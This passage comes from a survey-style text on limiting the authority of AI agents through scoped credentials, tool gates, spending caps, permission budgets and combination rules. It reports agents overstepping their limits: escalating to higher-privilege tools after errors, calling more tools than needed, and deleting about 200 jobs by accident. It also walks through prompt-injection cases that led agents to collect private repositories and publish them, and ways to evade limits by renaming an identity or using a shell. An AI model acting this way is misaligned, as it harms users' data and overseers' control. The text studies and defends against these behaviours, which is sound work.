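Parkinson and colleagues describe a GitHub token that gives access to every repository the user can reach, far more than an agent needs to summarise one repository's issues. They connect this to a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this, because GitHub would have refused the agent's requests for the private ones.

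"Every repository the user can reach" can mean thousands of repositories. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials left exposed on the web, found 119 GitHub tokens that together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496. These numbers may not be typical, because people who leak their tokens may be unusually careless in other ways. A principal can also easily be wrong about what an agent's credential allows. One developer in the study first told the researchers that his exposed credentials could only read public repositories, then checked and found that they had full access.

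A credential can also suit a task as a whole but be too broad for some of its steps. *Granite* (2025) examines GitHub's automated workflows, which receive permissions for a whole job rather than for each step. In one job, the first step fetches the code, the second finds which documents have changed, and the third checks them and posts comments. Only the third step needs permission to write to pull requests (proposed changes to the code), but all three get it. An attacker who took over the second step could use that permission to approve a change.

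The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes two ways to connect the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to GitHub. The user can install an app on chosen private repositories, or provide a personal token and start a session on any repository it opens. In sessions that Anthropic hosts, the credential stays on the company's servers, outside the machine where the agent runs. An intermediate program called a proxy adds the credential to the agent's requests and refuses requests about repositories not attached to the session. So even if the token is broad, the agent can't use most of the access it grants. The proxy doesn't stop the agent from fetching files from other public repositories through a different web address if the network settings allow it.

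Narrow credentials are inconvenient when tasks vary. Parkinson and colleagues note that the user who wanted a summary may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then may need it to work in another repository. The permission budget they propose is meant for such changes. Narrow credentials are easier for the finance manager, since paying invoices requires much the same access every month.

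### A gate with three checks

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, combine several of these limits in one gate. KAIJU is a program that takes a plan from a language model and carries out the tool calls itself. For a tool *t*, inputs *p* and user *u*, it makes a call only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. *t* ∈ *S*
2. *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*)
3. *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

The first condition checks scope, where *S* is the list of allowed tools. The model sees only these tools when it plans, and KAIJU rejects any other tool in the plan.

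The second condition is that the call's impact, *I*, must not exceed either of two ceilings. The tool's author sets the impact, normally 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting, and can make it depend on the inputs. The first ceiling, *σ*, which Guerin and Guerin call "intent", depends on who or what started the task. It is 0 for a routine schedule, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override. The policy sets the second ceiling, *c*, for the particular tool. If *σ* is 2 and *c* is 1, the call's impact can be at most 1, so even an override does not let the agent delete anything with that tool.

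The third condition is clearance. KAIJU sends the tool, inputs and user to an outside service, which replies "allow" or "deny". The service can have information that KAIJU doesn't, such as where a drone may fly. If the service doesn't reply, KAIJU refuses the call. KAIJU checks clearance last because this is the slowest check, and skips it if the call has already failed another.

For the invoice agent, suppose *S* contains one tool for reading invoices and one for making payments, with *c* = 1 for both. The manager starts the agent, so *σ* is also 1. The clearance service compares each payee with the supplier list.

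| Call | In *S*? | Impact and ceiling | Clearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Yes | 0 ≤ 1 | Allow | Runs |
| Pay a listed supplier | Yes | 1 ≤ 1 | Allow | Runs |
| The same payment, on a nightly schedule | Yes | 1 > 0 | Not needed | Refused |
| Pay a stranger | Yes | 1 ≤ 1 | Deny | Refused |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Not needed | Not needed | Refused |
| Pay a listed supplier for a bill the firm does not owe | Yes | 1 ≤ 1 | Allow | Runs |

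The model sets none of the values in the formula, so a planted instruction that fools the model cannot raise a ceiling. However, *σ* contains very little information about what the user wants. A manager who asks for invoices to be paid and one who asks for a draft budget both start the agent at level 1. In Guerin and Guerin's example, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the gate refuses because deletion has an impact of 2. This refusal is an under-grant because the user wanted the file deleted.

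Guerin and Guerin measured KAIJU's speed and the quality of its answers, but did not test whether the gate stops attacks. They also note that nobody has formally verified it.

### How agents choose among permitted tools

A gate determines which calls are possible, but the agent still chooses among them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have lower privilege and three have higher. One task is to change an employee's reporting manager. The lower-privilege tools make the change through the personnel system, which notifies people and keeps a log. One higher-privilege tool writes directly to the database and skips the usual checks, while another uses master credentials to change every company directory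 at once.

The lower-privilege tools had to be sufficient, since otherwise an agent might have had good reason to avoid them. Yang and colleagues kept a tool only if two language models both judged it sufficient, and then had human reviewers discard doubtful scenarios. Each agent had up to five turns, and its calls to lower-privilege tools could fail with a harmless temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The main measure was the share of scenarios in which an agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

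Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models had especially high rates, 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to choose a tool that used administrator authority or skipped a safety check than one that affected more people or systems than necessary.

Agents were much more likely to choose a higher-privilege tool after failures. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The measure is rather strict, since a person might also try a stronger tool after two had failed. But temporary errors are common in real services, so an agent that responds to them by using more authority will do so regularly.

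Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success training models specifically to prefer lower-privilege tools, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of such tool use to 27.0%.

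Agents also tend to call more tools than they need. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models requests such as "check my balance", which requires one call, along with other tools that would reveal more of the user's private data. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They called almost exactly the necessary tools when requests were precise, and about 2.7 times as many when requests were vague.

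They suggest an explanation based on the relative harm of two mistakes. If missing a necessary call is *r* times as harmful as making an unnecessary one, the best policy is to make any call whose chance of being necessary exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 9, the agent should make any call with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. They offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models perform the calculation. Listing the exact permitted tools in the prompt reduced the excess without lowering task completion, though somebody first had to know which tools to list.

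### Showing agents the privilege of their tools

Agents might choose tools better if they knew how powerful each one was. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models under five conditions. The first added a label to the end of each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The second used the prompt to tell the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level before escalating. The third combined the label and the instruction, and the fourth had neither. The fifth was a control, with a label of the same format that gave the tool's typical response time, to show whether any extra text would have the same effect. The first call to each lower-privilege tool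 failed and a second call succeeded.

The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most, were:

| Condition | Escalated before trying all lower-privilege tools | Used a higher-privilege tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label or instruction | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
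| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege label reduced early escalation by 19.3 points, its largest reduction on any model. The response-time label did not reduce early escalation on any of the eight models, so the information about privilege must have made the difference. But the privilege label mostly delayed escalation, as the middle column shows. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B escalated after a single error when it had no label. With the label, it tried each of the three lower-privilege tools once and then escalated. With the label and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked.

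The share of tasks completed safely rose from 18.8% to 51.1% only when the agent had both the label and the instruction. Even then, it used a higher-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. For five of the eight models, no condition raised safe completion above a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low completion rate for a different reason: it usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many principals would prefer that to unnecessary use of administrator access.

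These percentages depend a good deal on the test. Llama-3.1-8B escalated early in 12.9% of scenarios in this test with no label or instruction, compared with 55.9% in the original study. The labels perfectly separated higher-privilege from lower-privilege tools, which labels in a real system might not do. Replacing 30% of the costs with random values preserved most of the benefit on the two models that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this way.

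A tool list therefore limits which tools an agent can choose but does not make it choose well among them. If a narrow tool and a broad one can both do the job, the surest way to prevent unnecessary use of the broad one is to remove it from the list. If the agent will sometimes need both, the instruction and labels are easy to add.

The results also raise a concern about KAIJU, which hides the reason for a refusal so that the model cannot probe the policy. The model sees only that a call failed, and KAIJU then looks for another way to do the task, possibly with a different tool. ToolPrivBench suggests that agents turn to tools with more authority in exactly this situation. KAIJU's gate will still block anything above the ceiling, but the agent can use a more powerful tool that falls below it.

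### General tools and coarse labels

Tool lists work poorly when one tool can do almost anything. The usual example is a shell, which runs any command the agent types. An agent can use it to read a file, delete it or send it to a stranger, and the tool's name is the same each time. KAIJU tries to separate these uses by matching commands against patterns, so that a shell with a ceiling of 1 can run diagnostic commands but not destructive ones. Guerin and Guerin list this reliance on patterns as a limitation. A pattern that catches `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, could miss a short program that deletes the same file.

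A shell can also let an agent bypass the limits on other tools. If the invoice agent can read a file containing the bank credential, it could use the shell to send a request directly to the bank, avoiding the firm's checks on the payment tool. *CAGE* (2026) cites a stress test of Claude Code's permission system that found the same kind of gap, in which an agent could make a change through a tool that the system did not check. The firm should therefore leave the shell off the list or keep the credential out of the agent's reach, and preferably do both.

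Labels such as "read-only" can group harmless and harmful actions together. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, offers read-only, workspace-write and full-access modes, along with a planning mode. These are convenient starting points, and Agentao refines them with rules for individual calls. But the read-only label alone would let an agent read both an invoice and the firm's payroll. In workspace-write mode, Agentao requires the user to approve broad shell commands, which helps only if the user reads each request before approving it.

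Even a precise label may not show whether an action is excessive, because that depends on the task. *SkillScope* examines skills, packages of instructions and programs that people can add to an agent. One skill analyses a code repository, collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. The last two actions are excessive if the user asked only for a local summary of recent changes.

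SkillScope identifies such cases by checking whether the user's request authorises an action and whether the task would still succeed without it. The second test is much like the one Tschantz and colleagues applied to the physician's referral. SkillScope flagged 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or just under 10%, as over-privileged for at least one of the tasks it generated for them. The count comes from a detector and will include some mistakes. The detector also had to interpret each request, which a fixed label on a skill cannot do.

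### Paying the wrong bill

Suppose the firm follows all this advice. The invoice agent has no shell and only two tools, "read invoice" and "pay listed supplier". Its credential works only on the account for suppliers. Account numbers come from the firm's own records, and each payment must match the amount on an approved invoice. The agent can no longer pay a stranger, read the payroll or turn a £1,200 bill into a £12,000 payment.

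One supplier has sent two invoices for £1,200 each, and the firm has approved both. The first is for paper, which arrived. The second is for chairs, which arrived broken, and the manager has agreed with the supplier by telephone to pay once replacements come. The agent pays for the chairs. The tool, payee and amount are correct, and this payment differs from the one the manager wanted only in its invoice number.

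The firm could add a "hold" mark to its records and have the enforcement point refuse any invoice that carries one. This would stop the payment for the chairs if the manager remembered to set the mark after the telephone call. The agent could still pay for the paper repeatedly until the account was empty, because each individual payment would pass every check.

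## Caps on actions, spending and time

The invoice agent could keep paying for the same paper because each check covered only one payment. A cap on total spending covers all the payments together. Suppose the enforcement point refuses any payment above £10,000, and any payment that would bring the month's total above £60,000. The most the agent can pay out in a month falls from £500,000 to £60,000. That limit holds whether the agent misreads an invoice, obeys a fraudster or has some aim of its own, because the enforcement point only has to add up the payments and compare the total with the cap.

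### Calculating worst-case exposure

Let *B* be the balance of the account, *M* the monthly cap, *p* the limit per payment and *n* the maximum number of payments in a month. The worst-case exposure over the month is

*E* = min(*B*, *M*, *n* × *p*),

where a limit that the firm has not set counts as infinite.

| Limits on the invoice agent | Worst-case exposure in a month | Payments needed to reach it |
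|---|---|---|
| None | £500,000 | 1 |
| £10,000 per payment | £500,000 | 50 |
| 45 payments | £500,000 | 1 |
| £10,000 per payment and 45 payments | £450,000 | 45 |
| £60,000 in total | £60,000 | 1 |
| £10,000 per payment and £60,000 in total | £60,000 | 6 |

The limit per payment achieves little on its own, since fifty payments of £10,000 would still empty the account. Alongside the monthly cap, it leaves the firm's exposure unchanged, but the agent has to make six false payments to use up the cap, which gives someone at the firm more chances to notice. A limit of £2,000 would raise that number to thirty.

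Limiting only the number of payments is weaker still, because it does not limit the dollars spent. Dakota, a payments company, lets customers set limits for agents. When a customer changes the type of payee an agent may pay, Dakota requires the new rule to include an overall ceiling. If the rule also limits the amount for each payee, the overall ceiling must cap total dollars, not just the number of payments.

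The £60,000 cap is still £12,000 above the £48,000 that the purpose requires. If the agent pays the real invoices first, it can waste at most £12,000. If it makes false payments first, the firm can lose the whole £60,000 and its suppliers get nothing. A £50,000 cap would be tighter, but it would block the last payment in any month with two extra invoices of average size.

Monthly caps also react slowly. Microsoft makes this point in a post on TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of running agents. A single run can make a few hundred model calls and cost more than its task is worth, although no one call looks wrong. A monthly cap for the whole team will not stop such a run, but a cap on each run would.

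### Sharing one cap between agents

Suppose the invoice agent divides its work among three sub-agents, each with its own cap of £60,000. The worst-case exposure is then £180,000, and the firm has to count all three sub-agents' spending against one total to bring it back to £60,000. Parkinson and colleagues do the same with their permission budget by attaching it to the owner's chain of credentials, so sub-agents draw on the same budget as their parent.

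A shared total can still fail if sub-agents act at the same time. If £10,000 is left for the month, three sub-agents could each check the total, find room for a £10,000 payment and send it, spending £30,000. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies a standard database remedy to agents. Each agent must reserve its amount before acting, and the reservation counts against the total immediately. The agent then confirms the reservation if the action goes ahead, or cancels it if not.

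An agent can also get a fresh allowance by changing its name. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk about running agents at Anthropic, Malhotra (2026) describes a caller that uses up the allowance for "Sachin" and comes back as "Sachin two". His team there prevents this by sending every call through a proxy, which adds the caller's identity itself and ignores any identity the agent claims.

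Principals can reset a total by accident too. To change a limit, Dakota's customers used to have to cancel the spending authorisation and create a new one, which started with nothing spent. They can now amend the existing authorisation, which keeps the amount already spent. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and its principal raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left. Under the old system, it would have had the full 20,000.

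### Token buckets

A cap that resets on the first of the month lets the invoice agent spend £60,000 on 31 October and another £60,000 the next day. A *token bucket* avoids the sudden reset. It is a budget with a maximum size *C* that refills at a fixed rate *r*. Each action uses up some of the budget, and the enforcement point refuses an action that costs more than the budget contains. Over any period of length *T*, the agent can spend at most

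*C* + *r* × *T*.

If the firm's bucket holds £60,000 and refills at £2,000 a day, the agent can spend at most £64,000 in any two days, instead of £120,000. Over 30 days, though, the agent can spend up to £120,000 if the bucket starts full. A cap on every rolling 30-day period would limit the total to £60,000, but the enforcement point would have to store the date of each payment, whereas a bucket requires only the current balance and the time of the last update.

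### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues use a token bucket to limit authority rather than money. Under their proposal, *elastic least privilege*, an agent spends tokens on extra permissions for as long as it holds them. They trace the idea of pricing access to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report suggested that one token could represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Later schemes gave employees a new budget each period, and one scheme's designers worried that people would spend whatever was left before it expired. A budget that refills continuously gives people less reason to do that.

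The proposal has four main parts:

- The *baseline* is the authority that the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The *envelope* is the most authority it can obtain without a change of policy. Its owner sets this in advance.
- The *ceiling* is a set of combinations that the agent may never hold, however much budget it has. The organisation's security staff set it.
- A *lease* is a temporary grant of one permission above the baseline. It ends when its time runs out, when the agent gives the permission back, or when the budget reaches zero.

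Each permission has a weight *w*. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold a write permission for 20 minutes at a time. While it holds any permissions above the baseline, it uses up the budget at the rate

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h* × *w*,

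where the sum runs over those permissions.

The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If *φ* is the fraction of the combination the agent already has, *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*). In the paper's example, the ceiling forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for acting on the outside world, a restriction known as the rule of two. An agent with one of the three is charged 1.5 times the normal rate, and an agent with two is charged 3 times. The issuer (the program that grants permissions) never grants the third. It also counts permissions the agent has given back, because the agent may still have the information it read with them.

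The multiplier *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It is 1 for an agent's first request and higher for each request that soon follows others, even if those were refused. This increase fades with time.

Together, these rules limit how much extra authority the agent can hold over any interval. Let *e* be the total weight of the permissions it holds above the baseline. From time *t*₀ to time *t*₁,

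∫ *e* d*t* ≤ *b*₀ + *r* × (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + Δ,

where *b*₀ is the budget at the start and Δ is any extra credit that the owner approves. The bound follows because *s* and *h* are never below 1, so each minute costs the agent at least *e*. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, the right-hand side comes to 900 over an hour. That is enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour at the lowest price, and fewer once the multipliers apply.

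The bound holds regardless of what the agent wants or whether it looks at the prices, but only if the issuer controls every route by which the agent can act. Parkinson and colleagues consider this the most demanding of their assumptions. A forgotten credential inside a tool, for example, would give the agent authority it isn't charged for. The issuer must also be able to withdraw permissions promptly, because the agent can keep using them until then. Finally, the bound requires that each permission be labelled correctly and that the baseline not already contain a forbidden combination.

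### Two simulated tasks

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a programming agent whose user has two public repositories and 48 private ones. The agent can always read the public issues, which strangers write, so it starts with one of the three forbidden properties.

In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent first asks for read access to the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has found the fault and asks for write access, which gives it a second forbidden property and doubles *s* to 3. With a small surcharge for the repeated request, the rate rises to 14 units a minute. The agent makes the fix in another six minutes and gives both permissions back. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. An agent that asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

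In the other task, the agent is summarising public issues when it finds a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Each minute it asks to read another private repository. The charge against its budget rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 after the eighth repository, and the budget cannot cover a ninth. The issuer combines the ninth request and the next 21 into one question to the owner, who sees that an agent meant to be summarising issues is asking for 22 private repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight, having held each for between 11 and 18 minutes. The agent also tries twice to open a pull request on a public repository, which would publish the code. The ceiling blocks both attempts, the second after the agent has lost access to the private code.

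Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in these tasks only to illustrate the mechanism, and did not test a language model. The saving in the build task assumes that the agent responds to prices. That is doubtful, because privilege labels alone mostly delayed agents' use of stronger tools in the ToolPrivBench tests. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also want agents to use a budget to decide how to act, and observe that people currently tend to measure an agent's costs only after it has finished.

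The result of the attack also offers limited reassurance, because a program can copy eight repositories in far less than 11 minutes. The budget limited how much private code the agent could collect, but only the ceiling kept it from publishing any of that code.

### The Irreversibility Budget

A single use of a permission may do great harm even if holding it does none, so another approach is to limit the total effect of an agent's actions. Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent needs renewed human authorisation once the sum of its scores reaches a limit set by the commander.

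Mohammadi and Bindschaedler extend the idea to many agents at once. Each action uses up part of a budget equal to its *residual loss*, the loss that would remain after refunds and other attempts at recovery. Since nobody knows this loss in advance, they use a cautious estimate, such as a figure that the loss will exceed only 5% of the time. If the estimate would take the total over the budget, the agent can't take the action.

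Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents at one firm. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm is willing to risk $250,000 in a day. Then an alert about rising prices gives all fifty a reason to buy at once. On average the firm can recover three quarters of an order's value, but to be safe, each order counts against the budget at 52% of its value. They ran each version of the simulation 300 times.

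| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of what the firm would risk |
|---|---|
| Separate limits, 10 agents | Below 1 |
| Separate limits, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Separate limits, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Shared irreversibility budget, any number of agents | About 0.48 |
| Halting all agents once losses reach the limit, with no delay | 1.03 |
| The same, with a delay as long as the rush to buy | 2.2 |

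When each agent had separate limits, fifty agents together exceeded the firm's tolerance in every run, even though every order was within its agent's authority. The emergency stop did worse than the budget because it reacted to losses that had already happened.

The simulation assumes that agents often do the same thing at the same time. Records from AgentDojo, the collection of agent tests described earlier, provide some evidence for this. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action.

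A budget that counts the estimated loss from each order can allow more spending than one that counts the order's full value. In a simulation where some purchases were refundable and others final, it allowed 1.8 times as much. But the estimates have to be right. When charges against the budget were set at half their proper level, actual losses exceeded the firm's tolerance in 32% of runs while the recorded total stayed within budget. When they were set at four times the proper level, which is a much easier error to notice, agents could make only 5% of the purchases by value.

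Prices that are correct on average can also fail in a crisis. When the rush to buy lowered the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. An invoice agent would face a similar problem if it paid many suppliers in advance and a recession then bankrupted several of them. The budget therefore guarantees a limit only on the estimated loss. A plain cap of £60,000 is cruder, but the firm can't lose more than £60,000 through the payments it covers.

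### Hourly limits on deletion

The simplest of these designs came from an accident. Malhotra describes an agent at Anthropic that was meant to delete unneeded computing jobs. One step in its command returned nothing, which left the command without a filter, so it matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers. It was using Malhotra's credential and did nothing he was forbidden to do.

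A neighbouring team then capped the number of deletions per hour. People can override the cap in exceptional cases, but the override does not work from inside an agent's session, so an agent has to ask a person to run the command. Malhotra estimates that such a cap would have stopped the loop after a few tens of deletions. At the rate files were being deleted in the accident, a cap of 30 would have taken effect after about 14 seconds, well before anyone could have reacted.

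The team's limit applies separately to each kind of resource in each namespace, a division of the computing cluster. This lets the team give agents more freedom in their own namespace than in a shared one, but the arrangement has the same weakness as separate caps for sub-agents. If each of the 20 engineers had worked in a separate namespace, a limit of ten per namespace would have allowed all 200 deletions.

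### Spending limits in payment mandates

In 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for letting agents make purchases. A user who will not be present for the purchase approves an *open mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. The agent attaches the mandate to each payment request, and the companies handling the payment check the request against it.

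AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification includes several kinds of cap:

- an *amount range* for each payment
- a *budget* for all payments under the mandate
- a *recurrence* rule, which sets how often the agent may use the mandate and, optionally, how many times
- a range of *execution dates*

To stay within the budget, a new payment plus all previously approved payments must not exceed the maximum. AP2 is designed for shopping, but a mandate could allow the invoice agent to pay only the 25 known suppliers, only in October, up to £10,000 per payment and £60,000 in total. The budget does not reset, so the manager would sign a new mandate each month.

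AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* claims that even if a planted instruction misleads the agent, these checks leave the worst-case impact "strictly bounded". That is true only if someone keeps a running total. Farigate, which makes software for checking mandates, states that its product records the budget and recurrence rules but does not yet enforce them. An agent might also use a mandate meant for one purchase to approve two. AP2 requires the agent's side to prevent this, and payment companies are allowed but not required to refuse the second request. The current version of AP2 does not cover one agent delegating a mandate to another.

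The specification defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If one program writes a limit in dollars and another reads it in cents, or the reverse, the cap is wrong by a factor of 100.

A correct signature does not show that the user wanted that limit, either. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who manipulates the agent while it drafts the mandate can get the user to sign a wider limit than intended.

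The four designs differ in what they count and in what happens when the allowance runs out:

| Design | What it counts | When it refills | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic least privilege | Extra permissions, by power and time held | Continuously | The agent returns to its baseline, and the owner can approve more |
| Irreversibility budget | Estimated loss from each action | At the end of each period | The agent cannot act unless an authority approves an exception |
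| Deletion limit | Deletions of one kind in one namespace | Hourly | The agent has to ask a person |
| AP2 budget | Money | Never | The payment fails, and the user can return to approve it |

### A single irreversible action

A cap limits how much an agent does, so it helps little when a single action can cause the harm. The invoice agent could send the firm's payroll to a stranger in one email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. Some change nothing, such as reading an invoice. Some can be exactly reversed. Others can only be compensated for, which takes money or effort, as when the firm has to chase a supplier for a refund. The rest, including the payroll email, cannot even be compensated for. A better model or prompt cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it.

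Before letting an agent act alone, Malhotra would therefore ask whether it can undo the action by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If either answer is unsatisfactory, a second person or system has to approve the action. At Anthropic, an agent can switch a new feature on for internal users and off again if they report bugs, but it can't release the feature to the public. Parkinson and colleagues similarly recommend applying the ceiling to authority whose misuse is irreversible, or requiring approval for each use.

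Some errors are reversible but hard to see. Malhotra's team lets an agent switch a software test back on, because if that is a mistake, the build fails and somebody notices. Only people can tell the system to skip a test, because wrongly skipping one may let a bug through unnoticed. An hourly limit on skipped tests would reduce the number of hidden bugs but would not help anyone find them.

### Many small actions

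Splitting a payment gets around a limit on each payment, but not a cap on the total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attacker who divided a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each agent's limit, and all of it went through. With a shared budget, the attacker could move only $459,000, however small the pieces, because each piece used up the budget in proportion to its value. Giving each agent a maximum share of the budget reduced this to $200,000. When the attacker could pass the transfers off as refundable, they used less of the budget, and about $1 million went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore propose that trusted software decide what type of action each call is and, when it can't tell, deduct the largest amount that could apply.

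A patient attacker can also stay below a correctly set and counted cap. If the invoice agent pays its £48,000 of real invoices every month and sends the remaining £12,000 of the cap to a dishonest supplier, the firm loses £144,000 in a year and no payment is refused. A yearly cap just above the expected total would catch some of this, and an alert on unusual totals, which Malhotra recommends alongside limits, might too. His team tracks how many investigations into failed jobs an agent opens each hour. One morning the count rose far above normal, although each investigation looked reasonable, because the agent was opening a separate one for each of dozens of jobs that had failed for the same reason.

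### A drained budget

Six false payments of £10,000 each would cost the firm £60,000, use up the month's cap and leave all 40 real invoices unpaid. An attacker might want only to block the real payments. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists exhausting quotas and running up bills among attackers' goals, and calls running up bills "Denial of Cash".

Parkinson and colleagues accept that a planted instruction could drain their budget, and class this as a loss of availability rather than of safety. Their surcharge for repeated requests could make the budget easier to drain, because even refused requests raise the charge for later legitimate ones. A firm can limit the damage by dividing the shared budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, one group of agents completed only 48% of its work when a rogue group had no cap of its own, but 89% when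 the rogue group was limited to 60% of the budget. These smaller caps sit inside the shared one, so they do not add to the firm's worst-case exposure.

### Legitimate peaks

Suppose the firm's suppliers bill it for £75,000 in December. The cap blocks the last £15,000, so about a dozen invoices have to wait. The enforcement point can't distinguish a busy month from a fraud, because both appear as a higher total.

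In the purchasing simulation, a budget equal to the firm's tolerance allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of those after it. Once the agents had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget allowed more of the rush after the alert, but losses then exceeded the firm's tolerance in up to a third of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler had more success with a human authority who could approve a limited number of exceptions. This allowed 93% of the later orders and added $75,000 of risk, which someone had knowingly accepted.

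The finance manager can prepare for a peak that comes every year. Raising the cap to £80,000 only in December covers the extra bills without adding £20,000 to the worst-case exposure in each of the other eleven months. If the peak is unexpected, the manager has to decide, while suppliers wait, whether to raise the cap.

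## Rules on combinations and order of actions

Suppose the manager lets the invoice agent edit suppliers' bank details. Editing these details and paying suppliers are both ordinary office tasks, but an agent that can do both can steal by replacing a supplier's account number with a thief's and then paying that supplier's approved invoice. The payment passes every check described so far because the payee is on the supplier list, the amount matches the invoice and the total stays under the £60,000 cap. A fraudster could get the same result by sending the agent a convincing letter saying that the supplier has changed banks.

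Taken alone, the payment looks like one that follows a genuine change of bank. The enforcement point can detect a possible problem only if it has a record of the agent's earlier actions. With that record, it can apply a combination rule that refuses payment to any account number the agent itself entered, unless the manager has confirmed the number.

### Harm without an attacker

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, observed at Brown University with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another one, and then to publish the whole project on GitHub. The file contains a private key for an online service. The agent copies the file with one tool and publishes the project with another. The key leaks even though nobody attacked the agent and it did what the user asked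 both times.

Banning agents from copying configuration files or publishing code would be a poor remedy, because programmers do both every day. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off any blanket restriction, such as blocking the agent's network access, as soon as it gets in their way.

The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe can cause harm in the same way. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that discloses details of the appointment. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative rule that would prevent this by refusing any email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, so the rule would also block the notifications the agent is supposed to send.

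### The lethal trifecta

Much of the work on combination rules concerns *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in text that a model will read. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading, because the user's request and the contents of web pages and emails all reach the model as one sequence of text. He warns against giving an agent these three things together:

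- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An attacker needs all three to steal data: untrusted content to deliver instructions to the model, private data to take, and external communication to send the data out.

It is easy to accidentally combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. An email tool lets an agent read private messages and lets any stranger write to it. An agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect a high share of attacks, such as 95%, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works.

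Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a limit. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third item, so the rule also covers planted instructions to delete files or send money. The ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' permission budget applies the same rule.

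Meta's example is an agent that manages a user's email. Its developers can remove any one of the properties:

| Property removed | Restriction on the email agent | Effect on a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
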